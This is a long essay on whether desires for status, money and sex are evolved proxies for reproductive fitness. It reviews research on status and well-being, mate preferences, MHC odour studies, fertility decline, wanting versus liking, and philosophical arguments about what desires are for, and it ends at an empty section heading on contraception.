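The psychology paper *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems useful to them. The paper counts a motive as fundamental if it affects long-term well-being and health, drives many sorts of behaviour, and appears across cultures and personalities. People must also pursue its object as an end, or, in philosophers' terms, give it final value. A child's desire for ice cream fails this last test because it derives from hunger.

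The main rival theory is that people want status only because they want to be accepted and liked. Anderson and colleagues report studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods in which a person one standard deviation higher in status was, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Self-reported status still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. In an experiment, participants imagined meeting someone who commanded either a lot of respect or very little. Those who felt higher in status as a result reported greater well-being, although they felt no more accepted than the others.

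The review also describes a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which feeling respected predicted people's long-term feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need. But the survey measured respect partly by asking whether people felt proud of something, and proud people are likely to be cheerful whatever others think of them.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is fundamental. They have a good case against the rival theory, but other explanations remain. They note that people with high status get better access to scarce resources and more influence over joint decisions. People may want status for these benefits, which controlling for acceptance does not remove. The fact that status is good for people does not prove that they want it as an end either, since people benefit from vaccination without wanting it for its own sake.

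Wanting respect also differs from wanting to outrank others, because in principle everyone could be respected. In *Striving for superiority*, an experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Rayo and Robson's model of copying one's neighbours could not produce this desire to outrank others.

### Dominance, prestige and display

Anthropologists distinguish *dominance*, where people defer to a man because he might hurt them, from *prestige*, where they defer because he might help them. A big man may have both, since he can be frightening and also useful as an ally. Anderson and colleagues exclude dominance from their review, while most of von Rueden and Jaeggi's measures mix the two.

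Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011), in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, distinguished dominance from prestige among the Tsimane, who grow crops, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. They counted a man as dominant if he was likely to win a fight with another man, and as prestigious if he had influence across the community. Dominant men and prestigious men both had more children within marriage than other men their age, and the prestigious men's children were also less likely to die. According to a later review of research on the Tsimane, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, both groups also had more affairs. But only prestigious men married women who had started having children early, and this seems to have been the main way status increased fitness.

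The Tsimane are only one society, but the comparison suggests that something can bring reproductive benefits without people wanting it for its own sake. Dominance was associated with more births, yet Anderson and colleagues say that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental human need to gain influence through fear. A man who wants food, women and safety may use intimidation when it works, without liking intimidation itself.

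Economists have tried to explain a third way of getting attention, which is to spend lavishly where others can see it. De Fraja (2009), in *The Origin of Utility*, argues that men want conspicuous consumption because it once showed women how good they were at getting resources. The reasoning comes from a biological theory of costly signals. Suppose that a feast attracts a mate, and that for the host's fitness this is worth as much as a 5 per cent better chance of survival. A good hunter can easily replace the food, so giving the feast lowers his chance of survival by only 1 per cent. A poor hunter would go hungry and lose 10 per cent. Only the good hunter benefits on balance, so only good hunters give feasts, and a woman who prefers generous hosts ends up with a good hunter. In general, the signal is honest if

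*cost to the able man < benefit of attracting a mate < cost to the less able man*

The host does not need to know any of this. If selection gives him a taste for display, he will accept some danger to satisfy it, and De Fraja shows that maximising a utility function that includes conspicuous consumption can be formally equivalent to maximising fitness. In that case the taste for display is a proxy drive, but it works only while display is too expensive for less able men, which is less true now that they can buy the watch on credit.

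The economist Jason Collins is sympathetic to the approach, but he complains in *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap* (2013) that De Fraja's conditions for honest signalling are hard to interpret. Such a model also shows only that selection could have produced the taste. *Sexual selection of conspicuous consumption* (Koliofotis, 2022) sets out what must be established before calling such a trait a product of sexual selection. One would at least want to know whether women prefer conspicuous spenders to equally rich men who are discreet. De Fraja's argument also concerns display by men, so it does not explain why women buy expensive handbags.

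### What people find attractive

Evolutionary accounts of attraction assume that people like the features that used to indicate a fertile, healthy or helpful partner. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist David Buss, who in 1989 published a survey of 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Men cared more than women about a partner's looks and wanted partners who were on average 2.7 years younger. Women wanted partners who were on average 3.4 years older, and in 36 of the 37 samples they cared significantly more than men about a partner's financial prospects. Buss reasoned that youth and looks indicate a woman's fertility, and that a man's resources feed her children.

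Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood reanalysed Buss's data in 1999 and found that women cared more than men about a partner's earnings, but that this gap was smaller in countries where the sexes were more equal. They suggested that women look for a rich husband where they have little chance of earning much themselves, an explanation that requires no evolved preference for wealth. Kathryn Walter and colleagues (2020) ran a replication with 14,399 participants in 45 countries, and their results supported Buss on the sex differences. They supported Eagly and Wood only on age, since partners were closer in age in more equal countries but equality did not reliably predict the other differences.

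Both surveys record what people say they want. Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2008) asked 163 students about their preferences before having them speed date. The men said they cared about looks more than the women did, and the women said they cared about earning prospects more than the men did. After they met, looks and earning prospects affected men's and women's interest about equally. Both sexes still preferred attractive partners, so the result undermines the claimed sex difference more than the claim that looks matter.

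The evidence for claims about particular bodily features is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* (2022) combined 96 studies with about 177,000 participants. Men's strength and muscularity predicted both mating and number of children, though the correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.2. Height and a deep voice predicted mating but did not consistently predict number of children. A masculine face predicted neither. Researchers had also claimed that women like masculine faces more at the fertile point of their cycle, but Benedict Jones and colleagues (2018) tested 584 women repeatedly and found no compelling evidence of a shift.

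Many people find symmetrical faces attractive. This preference may be real, but the usual explanation, that symmetry is a sign of health because childhood illness disturbs growth, is doubtful. Nicholas Pound and colleagues (2014) compared the faces of 4,732 British teenagers with their medical histories and found no connection between asymmetry and childhood illness. The preference for women with a narrow waist relative to their hips may well have something to do with fertility, but it does not appear to be universal. It is common in Western samples, yet Douglas Yu and Glenn Shepard (1998) found that men in an isolated Matsigenka village in Peru preferred women with wider waists relative to their hips. Matsigenka men with more contact with the outside world had tastes closer to those of Americans.

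### Body odour and immune genes

In Rayo and Robson's example, the woman likes the smell of men with compatible immune systems. The relevant genes belong to the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), which helps the body recognise infections. A child whose parents have different MHC genes inherits a wider range of them and may resist more diseases. Mice prefer mates with MHC genes unlike their own, which they detect by smell.

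Wedekind and colleagues (1995), in *MHC-dependent mate preferences in humans*, looked for the same preference in students. According to Discover's *Scent of a Man*, Wedekind recruited 49 women and 44 men and gave each man a clean T-shirt to wear for two nights. The women then smelled shirts from men whose MHC genes were similar or dissimilar to their own. Women who were not on the pill preferred the smell of the dissimilar men, which also reminded them more often of present or former boyfriends. Women on the pill preferred the smell of the similar men.

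The finding became famous, but later attempts to repeat it produced conflicting results. In *MHC-correlated odour preferences in humans and the use of oral contraceptives*, Craig Roberts and colleagues (2008) tested women before and after some of them started taking the pill. They found no overall preference for dissimilar men beforehand, although the women who started the pill shifted towards similar ones. In a 2025 study, *Female-mediated selective sperm activation may remodel major histocompatibility complex-based mate choice decisions*, women rated the smell of similar men as more pleasant, the reverse of Wedekind's result.

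Pooling results helps when they conflict like this. Havlíček, Winternitz and Roberts (2020), in *MHC-associated odour preferences and human mate choice*, found no significant preference for dissimilar partners in odour (23 results from 10 studies), in the genes of actual couples (17 results from 6 studies), or overall (55 results from 26 studies). An earlier meta-analysis they summarise, by Winternitz and others, also found no consistent effect of dissimilarity. It did find a moderate preference for a different trait, variety in a person's own MHC genes.

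Studies of couples have produced inconsistent evidence for an effect of MHC genes. One team reported that some couples in the HapMap project, an international catalogue of human genetic variation, were unusually dissimilar in these genes, but *Absence of Evidence for MHC–Dependent Mate Selection within HapMap Populations* could not reproduce the result. A study of 872 American couples found no effect of these genes on who married whom. Kromer, Hummel and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of HLA on human partnership and sexual satisfaction*, studied 508 people and found that those with dissimilar partners were more satisfied with the relationship. But when Havlíček and colleagues pooled the studies of sexual satisfaction, the effect was not significant, and they saw signs that journals had favored positive findings.

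Havlíček and colleagues think it is too early to give up on the idea, since most samples have been small and few have come from outside Europe and North America. That is reasonable, but the evidence does not support the confident claims often made in discussions of evolved preferences. Rayo and Robson's argument does not depend on those claims, because the example only illustrates how a liking can replace knowledge.

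### Beetles on beer bottles

Animals provide much clearer cases of a preference that works against reproduction. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, will try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own and neglect the real one. He called such an object a *supernormal stimulus*, because it provokes a stronger response than the natural object does. Selection had evidently produced some preference for larger eggs, but no upper limit, because real oystercatcher eggs never get that large.

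*Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), by Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, describes a similar case on roadsides in Western Australia. Males of a large brown beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were shiny and brown like the females, and rows of small bumps near the base reflected light much as the pits on a female's wing covers do. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles in all. The males did not leave unless someone pulled them off, and one persisted while ants attacked him.

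Before there were bottles, a male beetle that pursued large, brown, shiny, dimpled things would have found females. Males today have the same preference and act on it as well as their ancestors did. Biologists call this a *mismatch*, meaning that the surroundings have changed and the drive no longer correlates with fitness as it did where it evolved.

Contraception is a mismatch too, but while the beetle has the wrong object, each of the couple in our example has a real partner, and only reproduction is missing. They also know exactly what they are doing. Pornography is closer to the bottle because the partner is missing, although its users know this. Whether they are deprived of anything by it is a separate question. For status, one could compare flattery from a paid assistant to the bottle, and real admiration that brings no children to contraception.

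### Rank and children after the fertility decline

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several hypotheses about why birth rates fell. One, called "adaptive lag", is that people kept their old desires for sex and status but acquired contraceptives. This cannot be the whole explanation, because birth rates in France were already falling in the early nineteenth century, long before the pill. Another hypothesis is that in economies with wage labour, parents can improve a child's prospects almost without limit by spending more on education, so they have fewer children and spend more on each. On this account, the concern with status reduces fertility rather than just losing its connection with it.

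In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether small families increase fitness in the long run by producing well-placed children who go on to have many descendants. They followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. People who had few children had descendants with better school results, more education and higher incomes, and the advantage was largest in families that were already well off. But this higher status did not lead to more descendants, even over several generations. Those who had more children had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

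Richer people do not simply have fewer children, however. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, used an American survey that began with 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964 and followed them into middle age. They sorted people into five income groups for their age and sex, did the same for net worth (assets minus debts), and compared these with the number of surviving children of everyone who had reached 45. They also allowed for education, religion and several other differences. The direction of the link depended on who the people were and what kind of wealth they had:

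| | Higher income over life | Higher net worth |
|---|---|---|
| **White men** | More children | No clear link |
| **Hispanic men** | More children | No clear link |
| **Black men** | Fewer children | More children |
| **White women** | Fewer children | More children |
| **Black and Hispanic women** | Fewer children | No consistent link |

The negative results for women's income may partly reflect the effect of children on women's earnings, rather than the effect of earnings on how many children women want. There is also little room for any effect, because modern families are so similar in size. Among white Americans in the survey, families with two children were about twice as common as they would be if everyone had children at the same average rate and only chance made family sizes differ. People who want two children, and know that others have two, will probably not have many more because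 of a promotion.

Newer Swedish data suggest that the link between status and reproduction has not disappeared entirely. Martin Kolk (2023) added up the incomes that people born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to 60. In every cohort, men with higher incomes had more children. For women, the link was negative in the oldest cohorts and gradually became positive, mostly because women with very low incomes had few children. Among men, too, much of the difference is between fathers and the childless. Von Rueden and Jaeggi likewise summarise several studies of industrial societies as showing that poorer men are more likely to be childless. There are exceptions outside Europe and the United States, such as a cohort of Chilean women in which those of higher social position had fewer children.

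In rich countries, men with higher status than their contemporaries still tend to have somewhat more children, at least when we measure status by income. For women, the link has been negative in many populations and may be changing. The link between wealth and children over time has broken down much more thoroughly, as the demographic transition shows. Since the desire for status is largely a desire to compare well with people nearby, it may still help a man have more children than his neighbours, even while everyone's families shrink.

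### From a correlation to an evolved drive

None of this proves that natural selection favoured the desire for status because of its effects on reproduction. For selection to have done so, people's ancestors must have differed in how much they wanted status, the differences must have been partly heritable, and those who wanted it more must have left more descendants because they wanted it. Rank could correlate with number of children even if these conditions were not met. For instance, healthy men might both rise in rank and father more children. Selection would then favour health, and ambition might make no difference.

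Von Rueden and Jaeggi describe their results as consistent with an evolved basis for status seeking, and the results don't support a much stronger claim. They also point out that high-status men's families need not have kept their advantage. If rank depended on a lucky combination of genes, reproduction would have broken up that combination in the next generation. Selection might then have favoured a flexible disposition, shared by everyone, to compete for rank when one has the strength or talent to succeed. Such a disposition is hard to detect in family trees because everyone has it.

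Much of the desire for status may also need no special evolutionary explanation. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that present social conditions would probably produce a strong desire for it anyway, since every group has differences in status and those at the top get attention, influence and resources. A child who wanted only those things might soon come to want rank as well. This could be true even though the desire appears in every culture, because rank is rewarded in every culture too. Stronger evidence for an evolved desire would be people caring about their rank even where it had never brought them anything else they wanted.

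Sexual desire is a much stronger case than status of a stand-in for reproduction. Until very recently, all of a person's ancestors had sex, but many of them must have had low status. Selection against indifference to sex would have been severe in every society and generation, and it would not have depended on a correlation of 0.19. The evidence is weak only for explanations of the details, such as why one face or smell is more attractive than another.

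## How a substitute comes to be wanted for itself

Infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones before anyone could teach them what sugar is good for, but they have no desire for money. Lea and Webley (2006) point out in *Money as tool, money as drug* that money has existed for only about 3,000 years, which is too short a time for natural selection to have produced an appetite for it. Yet most adults want money badly, and some keep accumulating it when they no longer want anything it could buy.

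People come to value things as ends in two ways. Some drives are inborn, like the taste for sugar. Other things start as means and become ends during a person's life. Strictly speaking, only inborn motives are proxy drives, because natural selection produced them. But some of the desire for status may also be acquired.

### Mill on money, power and fame

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill tried to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He took people's desire for a thing as evidence that it is desirable, so he had to explain why people also seem to desire money, power, fame and virtue for their own sake.

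Mill accepted that people come to want a substitute for itself, and he explained it by association. Money at first has no more appeal than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. Because it keeps leading to things they enjoy, they start to enjoy having it. The desire to possess money often becomes stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. Mill thought power and fame were slightly different because each also brings some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural, though most of their attraction comes from how greatly they help people get the other things they want. On his account, the desire for status probably comes from both this immediate pleasure and association.

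To keep happiness as the only end, Mill said that someone who wants money for itself wants it as a *part* of happiness, as a music lover wants music. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore found a "naked and glaring contradiction" in this. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a pile of coins is not a pleasure. The enjoyment of owning coins is a pleasure, but a miser who wants that enjoyment doesn't want the coins for themselves. Moore's objection damages Mill's theory of value more than his psychology, because association could turn means into ends even if happiness were only one end among several.

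Mill also held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon", a psychological claim that is easier to test. He expected careful self-observation to confirm it.

### Motives that outlive their reasons

The psychologist Gordon Allport went further than Mill, arguing in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He was opposing psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few instincts, for instance a collector's love of bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. One of his examples is a man who goes to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after he becomes a rich banker.

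Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept it up when they were full. In another experiment he cited, Willard Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched and cleaned them. A month later the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still made many cleaning movements. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the rats wanted to clean their ears, because a habit can continue without desire.

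William McDougall, an instinct theorist, had already objected that if practice turned means into motives, walking and dressing ought to be among our strongest passions. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still acquiring it. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Art, science and love keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes with them. The same could be true of rank, since nearly everyone has somebody above them, whereas a meal ends hunger for a few hours. But Allport's reply does not explain why people lose interest in some unfinished projects and not others.

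Showing that a motive has become independent is also hard, because one would have to rule out every present reward. Allport's everyday examples do not do this. The banker may miss the company or excitement of sailing, which he enjoyed from his first voyage.

Behaviourists had a simpler explanation, *conditioned reinforcement*. If a signal regularly comes with food, an animal will eventually work for the signal. Lea and Webley describe how B. F. Skinner applied this to money. Money comes with food, warmth, entertainment and much else, so it can be rewarding without a shortage of any particular one of them. A person who has just eaten will still work for it.

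Skinner's and Allport's accounts differ over what should happen when the original rewards stop. Conditioned responses usually fade, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that is no longer followed by food. If shops refused a currency, people who had merely been conditioned to like it should gradually lose interest, while a miser whose motive had become independent of what the money could buy would keep his hoard. Most people would probably drop the currency at once, faster than either theory suggests, because they would understand that it had become useless.

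### Money as tool and as drug

According to what Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only to the extent that, they can exchange it for other things. If this were the whole truth, the desire for money would need no more explanation than the desire for any other tool, such as a screwdriver.

Lea and Webley's alternative is Drug Theory. They use "drug" for any "functionless motivator", meaning something that has the effect of a natural reward without the contribution to fitness that the reward used to make. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. A male grayling butterfly will court a cardboard disc. Pornographic writing is further removed from nature, because printed words look nothing like what aroused our ancestors and arouse only readers who understand them. They class money, like such writing, as a "cognitive drug". They also count Skinner's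 and Allport's theories as versions of Drug Theory, because in both, money comes to reward people directly.

They also suggest that money exploits inborn motives, including a disposition to trade, which they trace to the exchange of favours, and the pleasure of playing with objects. If they are right, people may want even an acquired end such as money partly because of a proxy drive.

Brain scans by Samuel McClure and colleagues provide some evidence against a pure Tool Theory. Immediate monetary rewards activated brain regions that respond to immediate pleasures, even though the rewards were bookshop vouchers and participants had to wait days for a book. Lea and Webley think that a mere tool should not have this effect. But Robinson and Berridge note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that neurons which release dopamine, a chemical messenger, often respond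 more strongly to a learned sign of a reward than to the reward itself. The scans may simply have recorded a response to the voucher as a sign that a book was coming.

Lea and Webley concede that either metaphor, if made elaborate enough, could account for all the facts. Some commentators doubted their starting assumptions. Lea and Webley replied in *Money* (2006), defending the claims that money is an exceptionally strong motivator and that its strength requires a biological explanation. The safest conclusion is that most people treat money mainly as a tool, and that some of them have also come to want it for itself.

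### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed something close to Mill's view that desire and pleasure are one thing. They thought that dopamine made rewards attractive by making them pleasant. Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested this on rats, which cannot report their pleasure but lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as infants do. If dopamine produced pleasure, blocking it should have reduced the licking. To the researchers' surprise, it did not. Robinson and Berridge review this work and later studies of human beings:

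| | Pursuit of rewards | Signs of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| **Rats after the loss of 98–99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward areas** | None, including food and drink | Normal |
| **Rats with stimulated dopamine systems** | Increased | No increase |
| **People with suppressed dopamine** | Lower reported wanting | No change in reported liking |
| **Parkinson's patients, who lack dopamine** | Apathy in some patients | Normal ratings of sugar and milkshakes |

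The rats without dopamine would not eat voluntarily, so the experimenters put the sweet solution into their mouths. The rats' licking was more than a reflex, because their faces still reflected how good or bad the taste was to them. After training that gave them an aversion to the sweet taste, they gaped at it, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals made them lick more at a different taste.

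Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that dopamine produces *wanting*, not *liking*. Wanting here means that a reward, or something that signals it, draws attention and effort. Liking is the pleasure of getting the reward.

In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel, or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users similarly worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo.

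Mill could accept some of this. He wrote that people desire a thing in proportion to how pleasant the *idea* of it is, so they could still be disappointed when they get it. But the cocaine users didn't find the idea of one button more pleasant than the other. Mill might call their choice a habit, since he agreed that people often do from habit what they no longer desire. Habit would be a less plausible explanation of addiction in general, because addicts often have to find new ways to get money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase.

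The research also suggests how a sign of a reward could become attractive in its own right. Once rats learn that a signal comes before food, some approach the signal instead of the place where the food arrives. This behaviour depends on dopamine. Drug users sometimes seek out pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. Perhaps a job title or a bank balance attracts people in the same way, but that is an extrapolation from rats and drug users.

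Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react excessively to reminders of the drug. The effect can last for years, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. This wanting also depends heavily on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until shortly before they can smoke again. The theory applies only to vulnerable people, and Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted.

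Their 2024 review defends the theory in essentially its original form. They say that emotion researchers have largely given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, but they are not neutral on the question, and they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if it did. Rival theories put more weight on avoiding the distress of withdrawal, on habit, or on weakened self-control. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it focuses on increased motivation and neglects the processes that normally limit it. Another review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, examines the theory's scope.

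For everyday desires, the main doubt is how often wanting and liking differ. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats such cases as exceptions, often involving drugs or other artificial interference with dopamine. The forum writer Yvain gives two ordinary examples in the LessWrong post *Are wireheads happy?*. After one Pringle he badly wanted another, although his opinion of the taste had not changed. He also loved every minute of writing a novel but rarely made himself start, so he never got past the second chapter. These are only anecdotes, but most people could give similar examples.

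Yvain concluded that economists are wrong to infer what people enjoy from what they choose. A commenter objected that he was using "utility" in two senses, and Yvain agreed. A utility function that describes someone's choices need not measure their pleasure. A strong desire is therefore weak evidence of enjoyment, especially when a reminder has just triggered the desire.

### A promotion that disappoints

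Suppose a woman works for years to become head of her department, gets the job, and finds six months later that she is no happier. She may have wanted the job more than she would ever like it. She may also have mistakenly expected it to make her happy.

Economists have two related explanations for such disappointment. One is the model in Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's 2007 paper *Evolutionary efficiency and happiness*, which assumes two limits on feelings. Pleasure has a maximum and a minimum because it depends on physical processes in the brain, and people cannot reliably tell apart two options that promise almost the same pleasure. A kitchen scale has similar limits. If its few marks had to cover everything from a pinch of salt to a lorry, it would be useless for weighing flour, so its makers limit its range to the weights cooks use.

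Feelings likewise guide choices best if they are most sensitive around the results a person can now expect. When her prospects improve, that range has to move up, and a result that used to delight her becomes ordinary. Her colleagues' achievements also indicate what she could achieve, so the range moves with their success. Happiness therefore fades and depends on comparison. After her promotion, the woman compares herself with other heads of department. This is closer to a concern with rank than copying one's neighbours would be, because a colleague's success makes her less satisfied with the same result.

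Rayo and Becker's model deals with one choice at a time. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) adds a later period that depends on the earlier one. It distinguishes *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, the satisfaction a person feels after making it. In the paper's opening example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but people who live there are no happier than anyone else.

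If a person's errors in telling utilities apart are very small, the best utilities in the model are all or nothing:

*decision utility = 1 if total success > expected early success + expected later success, otherwise 0*

*experienced utility = 1 if total success > actual early success + expected later success, otherwise 0*

Say that the woman expects 4 units of success early on and 4 later. When she plans her career, she gives any total above 8 a utility of 1. She then gets the promotion, and her early success is 7. Her later success is 3, for a total of 10. She would have given this outcome a utility of 1 in advance, but by then her threshold has risen to 7 + 4 = 11, and her experienced utility is 0. A colleague who missed the promotion might have an early success of 1 and a later success of 5. His total of 6 would have looked like failure beforehand, but it exceeds his new threshold of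 1 + 4 = 5, so he is content.

Robson and Samuelson conclude that people who do not anticipate how their feelings will adjust have higher fitness than people who do. In the example, the woman's chance of passing the later threshold is one half whether or not she gets the promotion, so if she knew this, she would have no reason to try for it. Foresight does not always make people try less, though. In another of their examples, a person who chooses by experienced utility ignores present costs and invests as much as possible in the future. They therefore predict that people trained to think about their future satisfaction would appear more patient.

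Taken literally, the model overstates the disappointment. In the model, the promoted woman ends up on average no more satisfied than her colleague, but Anderson and colleagues found that people of higher status were noticeably happier. Cheerful people may rise more easily, which would explain part of this. But it seems likelier that feelings adjust only partly, or that respect from colleagues stays pleasant.

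The woman's attitude to her next promotion might show which explanation fits her better. If she misjudged how she would feel, experience should weaken her ambition. If her wanting no longer depends on her liking, she may apply for the next job even though she expects no pleasure from it.

### Proxy failure

In 2023 and 2024, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate on *proxy failure*, which happens when people or processes pursue a measure of some goal so hard that it stops indicating the goal. The opening article gave addiction as one example. It described the brain's goal as the organism's "fitness, utility, or wellbeing" and attributed addiction to a misguided reward signal.

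George Ainslie, who studies self-control, replied in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that this conflates what is rewarding with what is adaptive. He argues that the two inevitably diverge because of mismatch, which selection takes generations to correct. For example, a gene that makes alcohol less attractive has become common in some populations, but that doesn't help a person who drinks too much today. People judge their welfare by reward, and by that standard contraception increases their welfare even though it reduces the number of their offspring.

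"Inevitably" may be too strong to apply to every drive, since the pain of a burn still protects people about as well as it ever did. But the word does fit the drives for sugar, sex and rank, whose consequences have changed a great deal in a few centuries.

If addictions and ordinary goals use the same reward process, something else has to distinguish them. Ainslie proposes that an addictive reward produces a preference that is only temporary. One cause may be *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A common formula is

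*present value = size of reward / (1 + k × delay)*

where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1 per day, and let a smoker choose between a cigarette worth 50 and a healthier morning worth 100 that comes three days later. Ten days before the cigarette, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the morning 100/14, or about 7.1, so he plans not to smoke. When the cigarette is in front of him it is worth 50 and the morning only 25, so he smokes. Afterwards he prefers not to have done so.

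Unlike the addict, the couple who use contraception prefer sex without conception before, during and after it. Ainslie says that if an addictive preference were stable, it would differ from a normal goal only in causing an eventual loss of fitness. By this test, sex without conception is one of the couple's goals.

Ainslie also thinks that a substitute can become a goal because it makes a good story. People cannot observe abstract or distant goals directly, so they adopt signs of them, and a sign can be rewarding even if it predicts nothing. One of his examples is the belief that Matisse painted the picture one has bought. But if any story would do, people could reward themselves without limit, as a government can print money until it is worthless. A sign therefore has to stand out from the alternatives, perhaps because it is rare or an authority vouches for it. This might explain why people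 get more satisfaction from a title their employer gives them than from one they make up. Ainslie's short commentary reports no experiment on this point.

### Desire without its reason

These mechanisms work whether or not people know what a desire did for their ancestors. Robson and Samuelson remark that selection had no time to make drive-through breakfasts rewarding, but it could make satisfying hunger pleasant. A hungry driver who knows where the restaurant is will get breakfast without needing to think about descendants.

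The two routes differ most in whether the original reason was ever in the person's mind. A miser may remember that he started saving so that he could eat. The couple have no such reason to remember, and have to learn the evolutionary explanation of their desire from a book, just as they might learn what their livers do.

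## Which utility is the true one?

In the discussion under Heinisch's definition of wireheading, David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes that genetic engineering will make people far happier, wrote that evolution has created "ever more sophisticated counterfeit utilities" that tend to spread our genes. He said this is why wealth, power, status and access to attractive young women can seem inherently valuable. He called the idea unsettling. A mechanistic explanation might suggest that people value their friends for triggering a release of opioids, the body's own morphine-like chemicals, in the brain, and not for who those friends are, as people like to think.

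Pearce said that he was putting this provocatively, and earlier in the same comment he had objected to the word "counterfeit", which came from another commenter, Tim Tyler. Taken at face value, though, his claim amounts to an argument:

1. People want wealth, power, status and attractive partners because wanting them helped their ancestors to reproduce.
2. What people receive when they get these things is a pleasant state of the brain.
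3. So the things themselves only seem valuable.

It isn't clear what the supposed counterfeits imitate. For Heinisch, pleasure is the substitute, and fitness is one of the things it stands in for. But Pearce's counterfeits promote fitness, so they are hardly fakes by that standard. He describes only the opioid release as valuable ("subjectively valuable"). On the most natural reading, then, he treats pleasure as the real thing and power and friends as imitations, because people credit them with a value that belongs to the pleasure they cause.

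### What a desire is for

The evolutionary premise is better supported for sex than for status or money, but suppose that it is true of everything on Pearce's list.

The claim about brain states is true of the pleasure people feel when they get what they want, but not of getting it. Suppose a woman hopes that a friend abroad will recover from an illness. He recovers, but the news never reaches her. What she hoped for has happened, although his recovery has changed nothing in her brain.

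Even when she does feel pleasure, it doesn't follow that the pleasure was what she wanted. Her liking for her friend may depend on opioids and still be a liking for her friend, just as seeing a tree depends on a state of the brain and is still seeing a tree. The argument relies on treating the cause of a desire as its object. We can find the object by asking what would satisfy the desire. If she valued her friends only for the opioids, she would not care whether she spent the evening with them or had an injection with the same effect.

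A commenter called Ghatanathoah made the point with a story about Stan, who loves his family but believes that he really wants happiness and values their safety only as a means to it. A mad scientist kidnaps Stan and makes him choose between having his family killed while believing they are alive, and having them given a billion dollars while believing they are dead. Either way, Stan will forget the choice and never learn the truth. Stan follows his theory and has them killed. He chose well if he only ever wanted a feeling, but it seems much more likely that he was wrong about what he wanted.

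Power is a better example than the story, because readers of the story also object to murder. A commenter in *Why no wireheading*, another LessWrong discussion, wrote that "the semblance of power is not power". A politician who wants to govern does not get what she wants if actors pretend to carry out her orders, however much she enjoys giving them.

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, argued that hunger and delight in esteem are passions for particular things, distinct from the general desire for one's own happiness. A man who did not care what others thought of him would get little pleasure from their praise, so the pleasure depends on his already wanting their esteem. The argument works well for esteem but less well for sugar, which an infant can enjoy without having wanted it first.

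Pearce could repair the argument by adding that only pleasant feelings are good for a person. Friends and power would then be valuable only as means, and the conclusion would follow. But it would follow whatever the origin of friendship, even if everyone had learned to enjoy company from a manual. With the extra premise, the evolutionary story is unnecessary, and without it the story is not enough. (Evolution might still give people a reason to distrust their sense of what is valuable, but that is a different argument.)

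Some theories in the philosophy of mind make it harder to separate a desire's cause from its object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on biological functions. They usually take a mechanism's function to be whatever selection favoured it for doing. Such theories need not imply that the couple who use contraception really desire children. Selection favoured every drive for its contribution to fitness, so if that contribution were the object of the desire, hunger, lust and ambition would all be desires for the same thing, and the theory could not explain why hunger is about food. Its defenders therefore need to pick out nearer effects, such as eating or mating, and on that version the couple desire sex, as they thought.

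### Whom does contraception cheat?

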